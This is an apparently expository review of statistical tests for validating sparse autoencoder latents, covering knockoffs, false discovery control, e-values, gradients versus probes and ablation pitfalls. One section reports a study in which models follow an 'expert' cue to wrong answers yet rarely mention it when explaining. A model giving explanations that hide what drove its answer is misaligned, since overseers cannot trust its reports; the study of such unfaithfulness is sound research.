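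Knockoff+ controls the FDR, which is the proportion of false findings averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure with new sentences and new random copies. A procedure meets a 10% target if every list contains 10% false findings, but also if nine lists out of ten are perfect and the tenth is entirely false. Researchers can't tell from the guarantee which kind of list they have, so it doesn't justify reporting that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", as Enkhbayar says they can.

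Other methods support stronger statements. The textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) covers procedures that control false discovery exceedance, the probability that the proportion of false discoveries in a particular list exceeds a chosen limit. It also describes bounds on the number of real effects in every possible subset of the hypotheses. With high probability, these bounds all hold at once, so a researcher can explore the data freely and choose a subset afterwards.

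Enkhbayar also ran the experiment with only one random seed. Knockoffs contain random noise, so another seed would produce different knockoffs and probably a somewhat different list of selected latents. It would have been easy to repeat the selection with, say, 50 seeds and report how often each latent appears. The highest scores deserve particular caution because effects chosen for their size tend to look larger than they are, a problem Burns and colleagues warn about as the winner's curse. The top latent's W of 1.553 would probably be smaller on new sentences.

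### The latents that failed

The paper claims that the other 75% of the latents represent "noise or spurious correlations". Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not support this claim, and Hemerik advises making no claim at all in that case. Of the 383 latents that knockoff+ did not select, slightly more than half (203) had a positive W. That is compatible with chance, but also with a few dozen weak signals among them.

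Some latents may have failed because they were redundant. If two latents both fire on enthusiastic reviews and nearly always fire together, either one alone would be a good sign of sentiment, but neither adds much once the other is known, so both can get a low W. The test also accounts for only the other 511 latents, so a latent may be selected because it correlates with a more informative one that was excluded in the initial screening.

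Highly similar latents also reduce the method's power. Barber and Candès advise making each copy as different from its original as the conditions allow. Enkhbayar used a single value for this difference across all 512 latents, and that value has to be small if any group of latents is nearly redundant. Every copy is then close to its original, which makes the two hard to distinguish in the regression. Enkhbayar reports the upper limit set for the value but not the value itself.

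The paper calls the five latents with the most negative W, between −0.445 and −0.297, "actively misleading" for the task. But the method assumes that a useless latent is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one. Some useless latents will have a W well below zero by chance, and knockoff+ uses these latents to estimate its false positives.

### A gap that sorting creates

Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents' average W is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and that Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by a typical spread, is 1.79. Both measures of separation compare latents with W above a threshold to those below it, so a gap is inevitable.

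If all 512 values were pure noise from a bell curve centred on zero, the top quarter would average about 2.0 times the average size of the rest, and Cohen's d would be about 2.7, higher than the figure in the paper. The observed ratio of 5.4 is well above 2.0, but mainly because a few latents have very large values. The imbalance between the positive and negative sides is much better evidence.

The 77.4% accuracy figure has a similar weakness, because Enkhbayar measured it on the same sentences used to train the classifier. According to a figure caption, the classifier's inputs were only the selected latents, but according to the main text they were all the latents and their copies. The number of inputs matters because a classifier with more inputs can memorise more of its training data. With 4,096 sentences and random labels, an ordinary least-squares classifier would get about 57% of its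 training sentences right with 129 inputs, and about 72% with 1,024. The penalty in Enkhbayar's regression reduces such memorising, but by an unknown amount. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would have avoided the problem.

### Gaussian copies of sparse latents

The FDR guarantee depends on the copies. Enkhbayar acknowledges in the abstract that the method relies on a Gaussian approximation, but claims in the introduction that it controls the FDR without assuming normality. Latents are far from Gaussian, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero.

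The misfit is greater for some latents than for others. Seven of the ten latents with the highest W were active on more than half of the sentences. Latent 26371, which had the third-highest W, was active on only 5.2%, so about 95% of its values were zero. Its Gaussian copy will almost never be exactly zero. Counting zeros would therefore distinguish the original from the copy, so swapping them changes the joint distribution, which the first condition forbids. A useless latent may then no longer have an even chance of a positive W.

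It's unclear how much this misfit affects the number of false positives. The effect might be small, because logistic regression depends largely on averages and correlations, which the copies roughly match. A simulation could settle the question by keeping the real activations, generating artificial sentiment labels from 50 known latents, running the procedure many times and counting how many of the selected latents were not among the 50. Enkhbayar doesn't report such a test.

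### The label and the model

If the guarantee held perfectly, the 129 latents would, apart from some false positives, contain information about whether a person had labelled a review positive or negative. Enkhbayar makes the stronger claim that they are "computationally relevant", but concedes in the limitations section that association need not imply causal importance. The experiment did not measure what Pythia-70M does with the latents. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that controlling selection errors does not test the effect of intervening on a latent.

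Replacing the human label with the model's own output does not fix this, as Burns and colleagues explain. The output is a fixed function of its inputs, and changing almost any input changes the output at least slightly. The null hypothesis that a feature adds nothing is therefore false for practically every feature, and a list of all those features would contain no errors.

They propose a different null hypothesis, that the output is no more extreme than it would be if plausible random content replaced the feature. Their first test, the Interpretability Randomization Test, draws many replacements for a feature and computes a p-value by ranking the original output among the resulting outputs, as in the tests on randomised networks. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then corrects for testing many features. Their second test needs only one replacement per feature and uses the knockoff+ threshold,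 but its guarantee holds only if the features or the test statistics are independent.

The team worked with parts of a model's input, not with latents. In one photograph of two impala, replacing the animal on the right sharply lowered the probability an image classifier gave to "impala", while replacing the one on the left hardly changed it. LIME, a popular explanation method, had highlighted only the animal on the left. The same approach could work for latents if someone can generate realistic replacement activations.

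### Entangled latents and large samples

Even a correct test becomes less useful as the dataset grows. Most latents respond a little to things other than their main concept, so many will differ slightly between positive and negative reviews. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) proves that with enough data, all of these latents become significant, even after a Bonferroni correction.

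The expected test statistic for a fixed difference grows with the square root of the sample size, while the Bonferroni cut-off depends only on the number of tests. For 512 latents, the statistic has to exceed about 3.9. Suppose a latent's average activation differs by 0.1 standard deviations between equally large groups of positive and negative reviews. With 4,096 sentences, the expected statistic is 3.2, so the latent will probably fail. With 100,000 sentences, it is 15.8. At that sample size, even a latent with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations will probably pass, though it is almost useless for telling the reviews apart.

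The differences are real, so these results aren't false positives in the usual sense, but they are misleading if a researcher reads the list as a set of separate sentiment features. Knockoffs reduce the problem, because a latent that only duplicates another's information adds nothing once the other is known. But if 50 latents each give a noisy indication of sentiment, each adds a little information to the rest, and knockoffs will detect that in a large enough sample. Enkhbayar's 25% therefore depends partly on the sample size of 4,096 sentences, and would probably rise with more.

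A simple safeguard is to require a minimum effect. Hemerik gives the example of a null hypothesis that an average lies between −0.1 and 0.1, rather than exactly at zero. Under such a hypothesis, more data make trivial differences less likely to pass the test. The researcher has to justify the minimum, but readers can at least see which effects were considered too small to matter.

Mencattini and colleagues propose another remedy, which they call Neural Effect Search. They designed it for randomised experiments in which the outcome is a picture or a video and nobody knows in advance what the treatment will change. It proceeds as follows:

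1. Test every latent for a difference between the treated and control groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Of the significant latents, keep only the one with the largest effect.
3. Divide the data into groups with similar values of the latents kept so far, and test the remaining latents within those groups.
4. Repeat until no remaining latent is significant.

If a second latent differed only because it echoed the first, its difference should largely disappear in step 3.

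The team tested the procedure on photographs of faces, using an autoencoder with 9,216 latents. In simulated experiments, the treatment made glasses and hats more common, and the team sampled photographs to match. As the sample or the effect grew, every method found the two latents that best matched glasses and hats, but the standard corrections also returned a growing number of other latents, while Neural Effect Search returned few. When each method had to return exactly two latents, the standard ones usually found the latent for the stronger effect and then chose another that reflected the same effect. When there was no effect, Neural Effect Search returned no latents, and Bonferroni and FDR control returned almost none.

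The scoring somewhat favoured the new procedure because the researchers counted only one latent per concept as correct, although several others also detected glasses moderately well. The proof that the procedure works also needs strong assumptions. Each effect must have one latent that responds to it more than to any other effect, and grouping the data by latents that the treatment itself has changed must not introduce much bias. The researchers consider their strongest assumption to be that autoencoders can recover the underlying effects.

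A test on real data used 44 videos of ants, some of which had received a treatment. Because there were so few videos, the researchers dropped the Bonferroni correction, which would have protected against false positives among the 4,608 latents. The procedure returned two latents. One matched grooming better than any other latent did, and earlier studies based on biologists' hand annotations had found that the treatment affects grooming. The other responded to a black mark in the background, which was more common in one group by chance because the experiment was small.

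## Features that predict a behaviour but do not drive it

Given the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the language model Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues used a statistical importance score to find 39 latents whose activations predict the probability the model assigns to the right answer on prompts like this. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that ablation changed the model's activations only a quarter as much.

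The team chose this example after seeing the overall results. To qualify, an example had to be one where latents chosen for their causal effect outperformed those chosen by the importance score, and only this one did. It therefore shows how poorly a latent's rank can reflect its effect, but not how often that happens.

The importance score, correlations, probe weights and knockoff tests are all observational, meaning they depend only on the activations and outputs the model produces on ordinary prompts. Ablation and steering push the model into states that may never occur on such prompts.

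### What observation leaves open

Suppose a network has two activations, x₁ and x₂, which are equal on every recorded prompt: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The network might be computing x₁, or x₂, or any mixture of the form

F(x₁, x₂) = (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂,

because all of these agree whenever x₁ = x₂. Now a researcher raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ alone. The output changes by 1 − t. It rises by 1 if t = 0, stays the same if t = 1 and falls by 2 if t = 3. More prompts would not help if x₁ and x₂ were equal on those too.

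Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit points even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The proof assumes that adding a linear function to whatever the network computes still gives a possible network. Someone with access to the weights can resolve this uncertainty by calculating how the output changes when the activations move in any direction.

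In the team's experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions. The percentage is this high mostly because the groups of prompts were small. The team compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group had more than 11. Eleven points span at most ten directions, while each token in these models has between 768 and 4,096 activations. A large and varied set of prompts might cover far more of the space.

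### Why a probe mispredicts an intervention

The team's estimand is the first-order effect of an intervention,

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)],

where H is the list of activations, Δ(H) is the edit, F(H) is the output, ∇F(H) is its gradient and E is the average over prompts. If a latent has the value 2, and the output rises by 0.05 for each unit along the latent's direction, ablating the latent should change the output by about −0.1. One backward pass per prompt, the calculation that networks use in training, provides the gradient for every latent at once. Running thousands of separate ablations takes longer, and testing each one requires error control across the whole set.

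A probe makes a different prediction. It fits a straight line relating the latent's score to the output across prompts, then multiplies the line's slope by the average edit. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two predictions is an exact combination of three terms. Each has a toy case in which the other two are zero:

| Term | Source of the gap | Toy case | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
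|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt | F = x³, where x is −1 or 1; add 1 to x | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | The probe credits the latent with the effects of whatever varies with it | F = x₂, where x₁ always equals x₂; add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together | F = x²/4, where x is 0 or 2; set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

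The last case also shows a weakness of the first-order effect. Setting x to 0 changes the output by 0 or −1, for an average of −0.5. The probe is exactly right, but the first-order effect is twice the true size because the slope flattens as x falls. Gradients are exact only for very small edits, so the team had to compare them with real interventions.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one autoencoder at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on the log-probability of the answer on 1,755 other prompts.

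| Model | Selected latent-task pairs | First-order effect as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Correct sign for ablations, gradient | Correct sign for ablations, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The first percentage column compares the effect of steering by one unit with the probe's fitted slope. Noise in the slope could make this ratio small even if the two quantities were really equal. The team simulated that possibility 20,000 times for each model, and every simulated median was higher than the observed one. The evidence on individual latents is weaker, since the two quantities differed significantly in only 227 of the 756 pairs. In 141 pairs, both quantities differed significantly from zero, and in 27 of those they had opposite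 signs.

A coin toss would get about half of the signs right. The probes scored lower, probably in large part because the team counted a prediction of exactly zero as wrong. A probe predicts zero whenever a latent does not fire on the last token, the only token it reads. Using the average over all tokens instead nearly eliminated these zeros, but the probe's sign still disagreed with the first-order effect for 16% to 54% of pairs, depending on the model.

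In a separate test, the team steered 380 latents that had especially large probe slopes. For small steps, the gradient always gave the right sign and a closer prediction than the probe. This is close to true by definition, because a gradient is the effect of a tiny step, so larger steps are more informative. When the team steered the 756 selected pairs by as much as each latent's maximum activation, the first-order prediction was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of pairs, depending on the model. At five times that distance, most predictions were off by more than half.

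The gradient also helped the team choose latents. In 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, it ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first, compared with 3 for the importance score and 1 for the probe's slope. The researchers then chose up to ten latents per task on one set of prompts and ablated them together on another. In every combination, the latents chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slope. They also had a larger average effect than those chosen by importance score in three of the four models, but not in Gemma-2-2B.

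Guo and colleagues designed this last comparison after seeing their main results, but they fixed the design before running it. The comparison also favours the gradient, which estimates almost the same quantity used to rank the methods. The ranking does hold up on new prompts, which is still useful to know. The results cover only one layer per model and the probability of a fixed answer, and the Llama figures are based on just 23 pairs. The team leaves open whether any of these latents is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it.

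### Matching directions that never fire

In a toy network, a researcher can compare latents with the true features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes a small network trained to compress 32 artificial features into 8 activations. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on these activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose direction was most nearly parallel to it.

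A feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of its matched latent is at least 0.90. A score of 1 means the directions are parallel or exactly opposite. A feature is causally inert if its matched latent never fires on 500 inputs that contain only that feature. Ablating the latent on those inputs changes nothing because its value is already zero.

According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of recovered features were causally inert in a deliberately poor autoencoder. The 77% is 17 out of 22, but the 22 are all the well-represented features, whether or not they passed the 0.90 bar. Bal names only one of the 17 as passing it. On average, autoencoders with the same settings recovered about 11% of the 22 features, or two or three, so most of the 17 were probably not recovered at all. A rerun with new autoencoders and a test on GPT-2 have clearer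 denominators:

| Autoencoder | Causally inert | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network, poor, first run | 17 (77%) | 22 well-represented features |
| Toy network, poor, rerun | 3 (17%) | 18 recovered features |
| Toy network, good, rerun | 2 (9%) | 22 recovered features |
| GPT-2 | 1 (14%) | 7 of 83 concepts, recovered at a bar of 0.5 |

The poor autoencoder recovered far more features in the rerun than in the first run, so the two runs are hard to compare. The GPT-2 result is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 58%. It also uses only the last token of eight prompts per concept, so a latent that fired only earlier would still count as inert.

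All five inert features in the toy rerun have the same cause. The network stores two features in opposite directions along one axis, like the two features that share the unit h = f₁ − f₂. The autoencoder learns one latent for the axis, and this latent can only fire on the positive side. Because the matching ignores signs, it pairs the latent with both features. One latent had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997 with a feature on which it never fired, but it fired every time on the feature stored in the opposite direction. Checking the sign would have ruled out all five matches. The rerun is therefore a good argument against ignoring signs, but weak evidence of a wider problem with autoencoders.

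Some of these latents could still steer the feature they failed to detect. When Bal set one to a negative value, which it never takes on its own, the output for the opposite feature moved 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average. Such a latent, which Bal calls read-inert but not write-inert, would be useless for monitoring the feature even though it would steer it well.

An experiment on an image model also suggests that direction alone is a poor basis for matching latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares latents from separately trained autoencoders. As a sanity check, it includes pairs with identical directions but shuffled activations, and none of them passes its test.

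### Single-word latents in different autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of real language models, but some latents have a fairly obvious function. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied latents that respond to one word and its variants. Ablating such a latent should lower the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

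The team compared GemmaScope, LlamaScope and a set of BatchTopK autoencoders, three families with different training recipes. It ablated single-word latents, whose directions aligned unusually well with one token's embedding, and used random latents from the same autoencoder with roughly similar activations as controls. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, ablating the single-word latents lowered their words' logits significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 cases.

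Those 208 cases are layers, counted across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, and a layer can pass the significance test even when most of its latents have small effects. The result therefore does not mean that 86% of the latents matter. The team also sorted 26,594 single-word latents by type of word. Ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number latents but only 13% of ordinary-noun latents, which made up half of the total.

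The selection method might also have favoured the expected result, because removing a direction that resembles a word's embedding may lower that word's score almost automatically. The team tested this in nine layers, using control directions that aligned equally well with an embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of them.

Cho and colleagues also measured recovery. They read the activations just after the ablation as if they were the model's final activations, and ranked all the words by their scores. A latent counts as recovered if its word's average rank is no more than about twice what it was before the ablation. Recovery was 96–98% for LlamaScope, but 62–71% for GemmaScope on two Gemma 2 models. On the smaller Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope reached 91%, while BatchTopK was at 68%.

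The team concludes that a latent's causal role depends on which autoencoder it comes from. The Gemma-3-1B figures support this because they compare two autoencoder families on the same model. The LlamaScope figures are weaker evidence because they come from two Llama-based models, while the other families' figures come mostly from Gemma models. The activation function alone does not seem to explain the differences. In one comparison on the same words, BatchTopK latents had larger effects than GemmaScope's JumpReLU latents, but when the team varied only the activation function, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK latents.

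### How ablation and patching mislead

A model may use a latent's information even when recovery is high. Ablating LlamaScope's single-word latents lowered the word's logit in 88% of cases, though the word's rank hardly changed. The remaining activations evidently still identified the word. The team took this measurement before any later layer had run, so the latent's information was redundant, already present elsewhere.

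Like compensation by later components, redundancy makes ablation understate a component's importance. Suppose two latents a and b both have the value 1, and the score for the answer is min(1, a + b). Ablating either one leaves the score at 1, so each seems irrelevant. The gradient with respect to each latent is also 0, because a small change to one keeps the sum above 1. The researcher sees that they matter only by ablating both, which lowers the score to 0.

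Patching a direction can activate a pathway that is normally dormant, which can lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the model uses the information the direction carries. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes work by Makelov and colleagues on this illusion.

This can happen with only two units, x and y. Unit x is 1 on French text and −1 on English text but has no influence on the output. The output equals y, which is 0 on all ordinary text. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 weights the two units equally and separates the languages perfectly, since the projection onto v is 1/√2 on French and −1/√2 on English.

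Suppose a researcher runs the network on a French text and replaces only the value along v with the value from an English text. The activations (x, y) change from (1, 0) to (0, −1), so the output falls from 0 to −1. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses its information about language, when x never affects the output and y changes only if someone intervenes. Patching both units completely would reveal the mistake, because it would give (−1, 0) and leave the output at 0.

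A gradient would predict the effect of the misleading patch exactly. Guo and colleagues' measure therefore has the same limitation, because it can describe an intervention correctly even if the model never does anything similar by itself.

### Controls for specificity

An intervention can also have a real effect that is unrelated to the concept in the label. Eftekharizadeh studied this with multiple-choice questions, each preceded by the claim that an expert had judged a particular wrong option to be correct. In three language models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

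Three methods gave encouraging results, but each failed a control. The first ranked the model's components by their effect on the explanation. On one set of questions, the top components accounted for 2.4 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kind. On an independent set, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.

The second method patched activations from the answering stage into the explanation stage, which shifted the model's prediction for the explanation's first token by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of the option named. With a better-matched control, the difference between the patch's effect and the control's was −0.0017 (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022).

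The third method found directions that encode which option the cue names. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions explained about 95% of the variance in how new activations changed with the cue. Removing the relevant direction shifted the prediction by 0.0028, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. The effect was tiny, but its confidence interval excluded zero, and it was clearly larger than that of random directions with a realistic spread.

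Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting procedure with scrambled cue labels. Removing the resulting directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. This failed the test set in advance, which required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%. The control edits were about the same size as the original ones, so edit size does not explain the failure.

This control may be too strict because it fits the scrambled directions to the same activation differences, which consist mostly of information about the cue. The scrambled directions therefore probably contain some of that information, and removing them may weaken the cue itself. The test shows that the direction for one pair of options has little effect beyond that of similar directions, but it is weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh says only that the results fail to establish that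 the explanation uses it.

The same kind of control would help with the invented ablation data, in which the score fell on 16 of 20 prompts. Suppose ablating a direction fitted to scrambled labels lowers the score on 14 of those 16 prompts and on no others. The original p-value of 0.012 still holds, but the two ablations differ on only two prompts. A sign test on those two gives p = 0.5, so there is almost no evidence that the feature's meaning matters.

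Eftekharizadeh later applied the third method to a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. The cue changed fewer of its answers (30 percentage points, against 64 in the 3B model) but was almost as easy to decode. Removing the direction had a small effect on the questions used to choose the settings, with a confidence interval above zero, but on the final test questions the estimate changed sign and its interval included zero.

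Another intervention on this model did pass every preset criterion. It replaced the direction's value with the value from a run with a different cue, rather than removing it. The effect was 0.00047, or about a twentieth of one percent of the effect of changing the cue. But the edit along the cue direction was nearly three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as that along the random direction, so the difference in effect may just reflect the difference in size.

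## Switching features off and stopping when the evidence suffices

If a researcher ablates a feature on 20 prompts and gets an unclear result, they can usually write more prompts, and will naturally want to run another 20 and look again. An ordinary p-value isn't valid if they do, because the calculation assumes that they fixed the number of prompts before seeing any results.

If ablation is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, a sign test on 20 prompts is significant 4.1% of the time, and a sign test on 40 prompts 3.8% of the time. But a researcher who tests 20 prompts, and adds 20 more only if the first result isn't significant, gets a false positive 6.7% of the time. The rate rises with more checks. In large samples, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level produce a false positive about 19% of the time, and a hundred checks about 37%. A researcher who can keep adding prompts and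 retesting without limit will eventually find a significant effect for a feature that does nothing.

Statisticians can correct for checks planned in advance, and e-values also allow unplanned ones. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, blame much of the recent reproducibility crisis in science on the misuse of p-values when researchers look at their results early, stop when they like or continue an experiment that seemed promising.

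### A bet against the null hypothesis

In the invented data set, ablating a feature lowered the score on 16 of 20 prompts. Imagine that the researcher starts with 1 unit of money and, before each prompt, stakes half of her current wealth at even odds that ablation will lower the score. A fall multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and a rise multiplies it by 0.5. After 16 falls and 4 rises she has

1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 41.

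If the null hypothesis is true, falls and rises are equally likely, so each bet multiplies her wealth by 1 on average. Her final wealth is therefore an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise its average would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1.

The same limit applies to the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20, however long she plays, because she could stop at that moment and no stopping rule can make a fair game profitable. A running total with this property is called an e-process. For a single test at the 5% level, the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20, and her wealth of 41 exceeds it. She could have stopped after eight prompts if all eight had been falls, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. If the four rises had come first, she would have needed 19 prompts.

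This bet pays only for falls, whereas the p-value of 0.012 was two-sided. To allow for both directions, she can put half of the money on falls and half on rises, which leaves her with about 20.5 and barely passes. Being able to stop at any time also weakens the result. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so the one-sided bet gives 1/41 = 0.024, while the one-sided sign test gives 0.006.

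The result also depends on the stake. Staking 60% of her wealth each time would have produced 47, the most possible with a constant stake on these data. Staking 10% or 90% would have produced only about 3. She must choose each stake before seeing that bet's result, but she may use earlier results to choose it. Staking half is the best constant choice if the true share of falls is 75%. If the true share is below about 63%, staking half shrinks her wealth in the long run, even if the feature has a real effect.

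E-values are easy to combine across experiments. If a second team sees the first e-value of 41, decides to continue and gets 12 falls on 20 new prompts, the same stakes multiply the wealth by 0.51, for a total of about 21. The teams may multiply the two e-values even though the first result prompted the second experiment, a situation in which ordinary p-values are hard to combine. But the bets are fair only if, under the null hypothesis, each new prompt has an even chance of a fall regardless of the earlier results. Five paraphrases of one question would break this condition, as they would for the sign test.

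Ramdas and Wang don't want to abolish p-values. They suggest that p-values may be better in rigid designs and e-values in open-ended ones.

### Testing many features

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values. Their version, e-BH, controls the false discovery rate at level α among m features:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
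2. Find the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(αk).
3. Report the k features with the largest e-values.

With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of 89/0.05 = 1,780. Two discoveries need 890 each, and six need about 297 each. The feature with an e-value of 41 would therefore fail. If the researcher ran 20 more prompts and again saw 16 falls, the e-value would rise to about 1,685, which is enough if the feature is one of six discoveries but slightly too low if it is the only one.

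*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) contains a short proof that e-BH keeps the expected proportion of false findings at or below α. If e-BH reports k features, each false positive adds 1/k to the proportion of false findings. Every reported feature has an e-value e of at least m/(αk), so 1/k is at most αe/m. The e-value of a feature with no effect averages at most 1, so each such feature adds at most α/m to the expected proportion. There are at most m such features, so the total is at most α.

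The proof only adds up averages, which works whether or not the e-values are dependent. This matters for ablations, because researchers run all the candidates on the same prompts and many latents fire together. Under some kinds of dependence, the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can exceed its target by a factor of up to roughly the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). For 89 tests the factor is about 5, so with a 5% target the actual rate would be about 25% in the worst case.

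The disadvantage is lower power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) points out that, in practice, e-BH often makes far fewer errors than its target allows and so misses real effects.

### Six features for indirect objects

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML workshop, 2026) applies these tools to ablation. For each candidate latent, Khera builds an e-process from paired ablations, which compare the model's output with and without the latent. The e-BH procedure then selects among the candidates. The researcher may look at all the e-processes before deciding whether to stop, as long as every bet is fair given everything seen so far.

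ICML's website has only the abstract, which doesn't explain how Khera placed the bets, how many prompts the experiments used or where the candidates came from.

In a synthetic task with known answers, the procedure made no false discoveries in ten runs at a target of 5%, and it found features with large effects more often than those with small ones. Ten clean runs are weak evidence of a low error rate, because they are compatible with up to a 26% chance of a false discovery in each run. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the procedure. The lack of errors is also consistent with e-BH's reputation for being conservative.

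The second experiment used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Khera tested 89 candidate latents at a level of 0.05 and found six. Under the standard e-BH rule, all six must have had e-values of at least 297, and the seventh-highest e-value must have been below about 254, or the procedure would have reported seven latents.

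According to the abstract, five of the six have published interpretations that fit the structure of the task. That is encouraging, but we would need to compare it with how many of the other 83 candidates also have such interpretations. If the candidates came from a list of latents already suspected of involvement in IOI, five out of six could be typical of the whole list.

The abstract also mentions no comparison with random latents of similar strength. Later components partly compensate for an ablation, so the model may use some of the 83 latents that failed.

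### Why knockoffs found none

On the same data, Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found no features. The two methods test different null hypotheses, so this result doesn't show that e-values are more powerful. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about a label, whereas Khera tests whether removing the latent changes what the model does, and a latent can pass either test and fail the other.

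Enkhbayar, who applied knockoffs to sentiment latents, had written that causal interventions provide evidence of a feature's importance but don't correct for testing thousands of features. Khera's procedure adds that correction, so it complements the knockoff method more than it competes with it.

If Khera used knockoff+ at a level of 0.05, the shortest possible list had 20 latents, so the method could not have reported six, however strong the evidence for them. "None" might then mean that there were 15 good candidates, which was too few to report.

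Another study of the same model and task found many more latents by looking at associations. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, and it failed about 61 of them. They tested whether the activity of each of the 24,576 latents in a layer 8 autoencoder differed between failures and successes. After a Holm correction, which controls the family-wise error rate at the same level as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects, 146 latents remained significant. These latents help predict when the model fails, but they may respond to something the difficult prompts share, such as particular wording, without contributing to the failure.

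### Betting on whether a prediction depends on a concept

With ablation, the obvious bet is on whether the score will fall or rise. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, devised bets to test, without intervention, whether an image classifier's predictions depend on a concept such as "tail". They measure how much of the concept is in a picture by how closely the network's activations align with the concept's direction.

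Suppose one picture has a high "dog" score and a lot of "tail", and another has little of either. Swapping their "tail" values creates two artificial pairs, a high "dog" score with little "tail" and a low "dog" score with a lot. A function fitted to earlier pictures rates how typical each pair looks, and the bet wins when the real pairs get the higher rating. Under the null hypothesis that the prediction and the concept are independent, the real and swapped pairs are equally probable, so gains and losses balance on average.

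The team tests three null hypotheses in this way:

- Over all pictures, the prediction is independent of the concept.
- The prediction is independent of the concept once the other concepts are known. "Stick" may go with "dog" only because both go with "tail" and "paws".
- In one particular picture, the observed amount of the concept makes no difference to the distribution of the prediction, given some of the other concepts.

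The first test needs only real pictures, but the two that take other concepts as known also need realistic random values for whatever those concepts do not determine. As with knockoffs, the guarantee depends on how realistic these values are.

Teneggi and Sulam checked the method on a network trained to count coloured digits in artificial pictures. The number of red threes depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, but not on blue twos or purple sevens. The first test controlled false positives for both irrelevant digits. The second also correctly handled blue zeros, which are related to red threes only through green fives. But with a linear kernel to rate the pairs, the second test almost never rejected anything, even for digits that mattered, because a poor bet, though still valid, wins too little to detect a real effect.

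The team ranks concepts by how quickly their wealth reaches the threshold, reasoning that stronger dependence is easier to detect. This ranking is only a rough guide, because luck and the quality of the bets also affect the speed. With just 100 pictures, the second test ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives. Teneggi and Sulam say guarantees for these rejection times remain an open question.

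On photographs of animals, they tested ten concepts that were most frequent in human annotations for each of ten species and ten that were absent. They then compared each method's ten top-ranked concepts with the annotations. The F1 score was 0.65 for the first test, 0.57 for the second and 0.53 for an older method that trains a separate linear model. Picking ten of the 20 concepts at random would score 0.50 on average, so the improvement over chance is modest. The annotations are an imperfect standard, though, since a network may treat the absence of stripes as evidence for a species.

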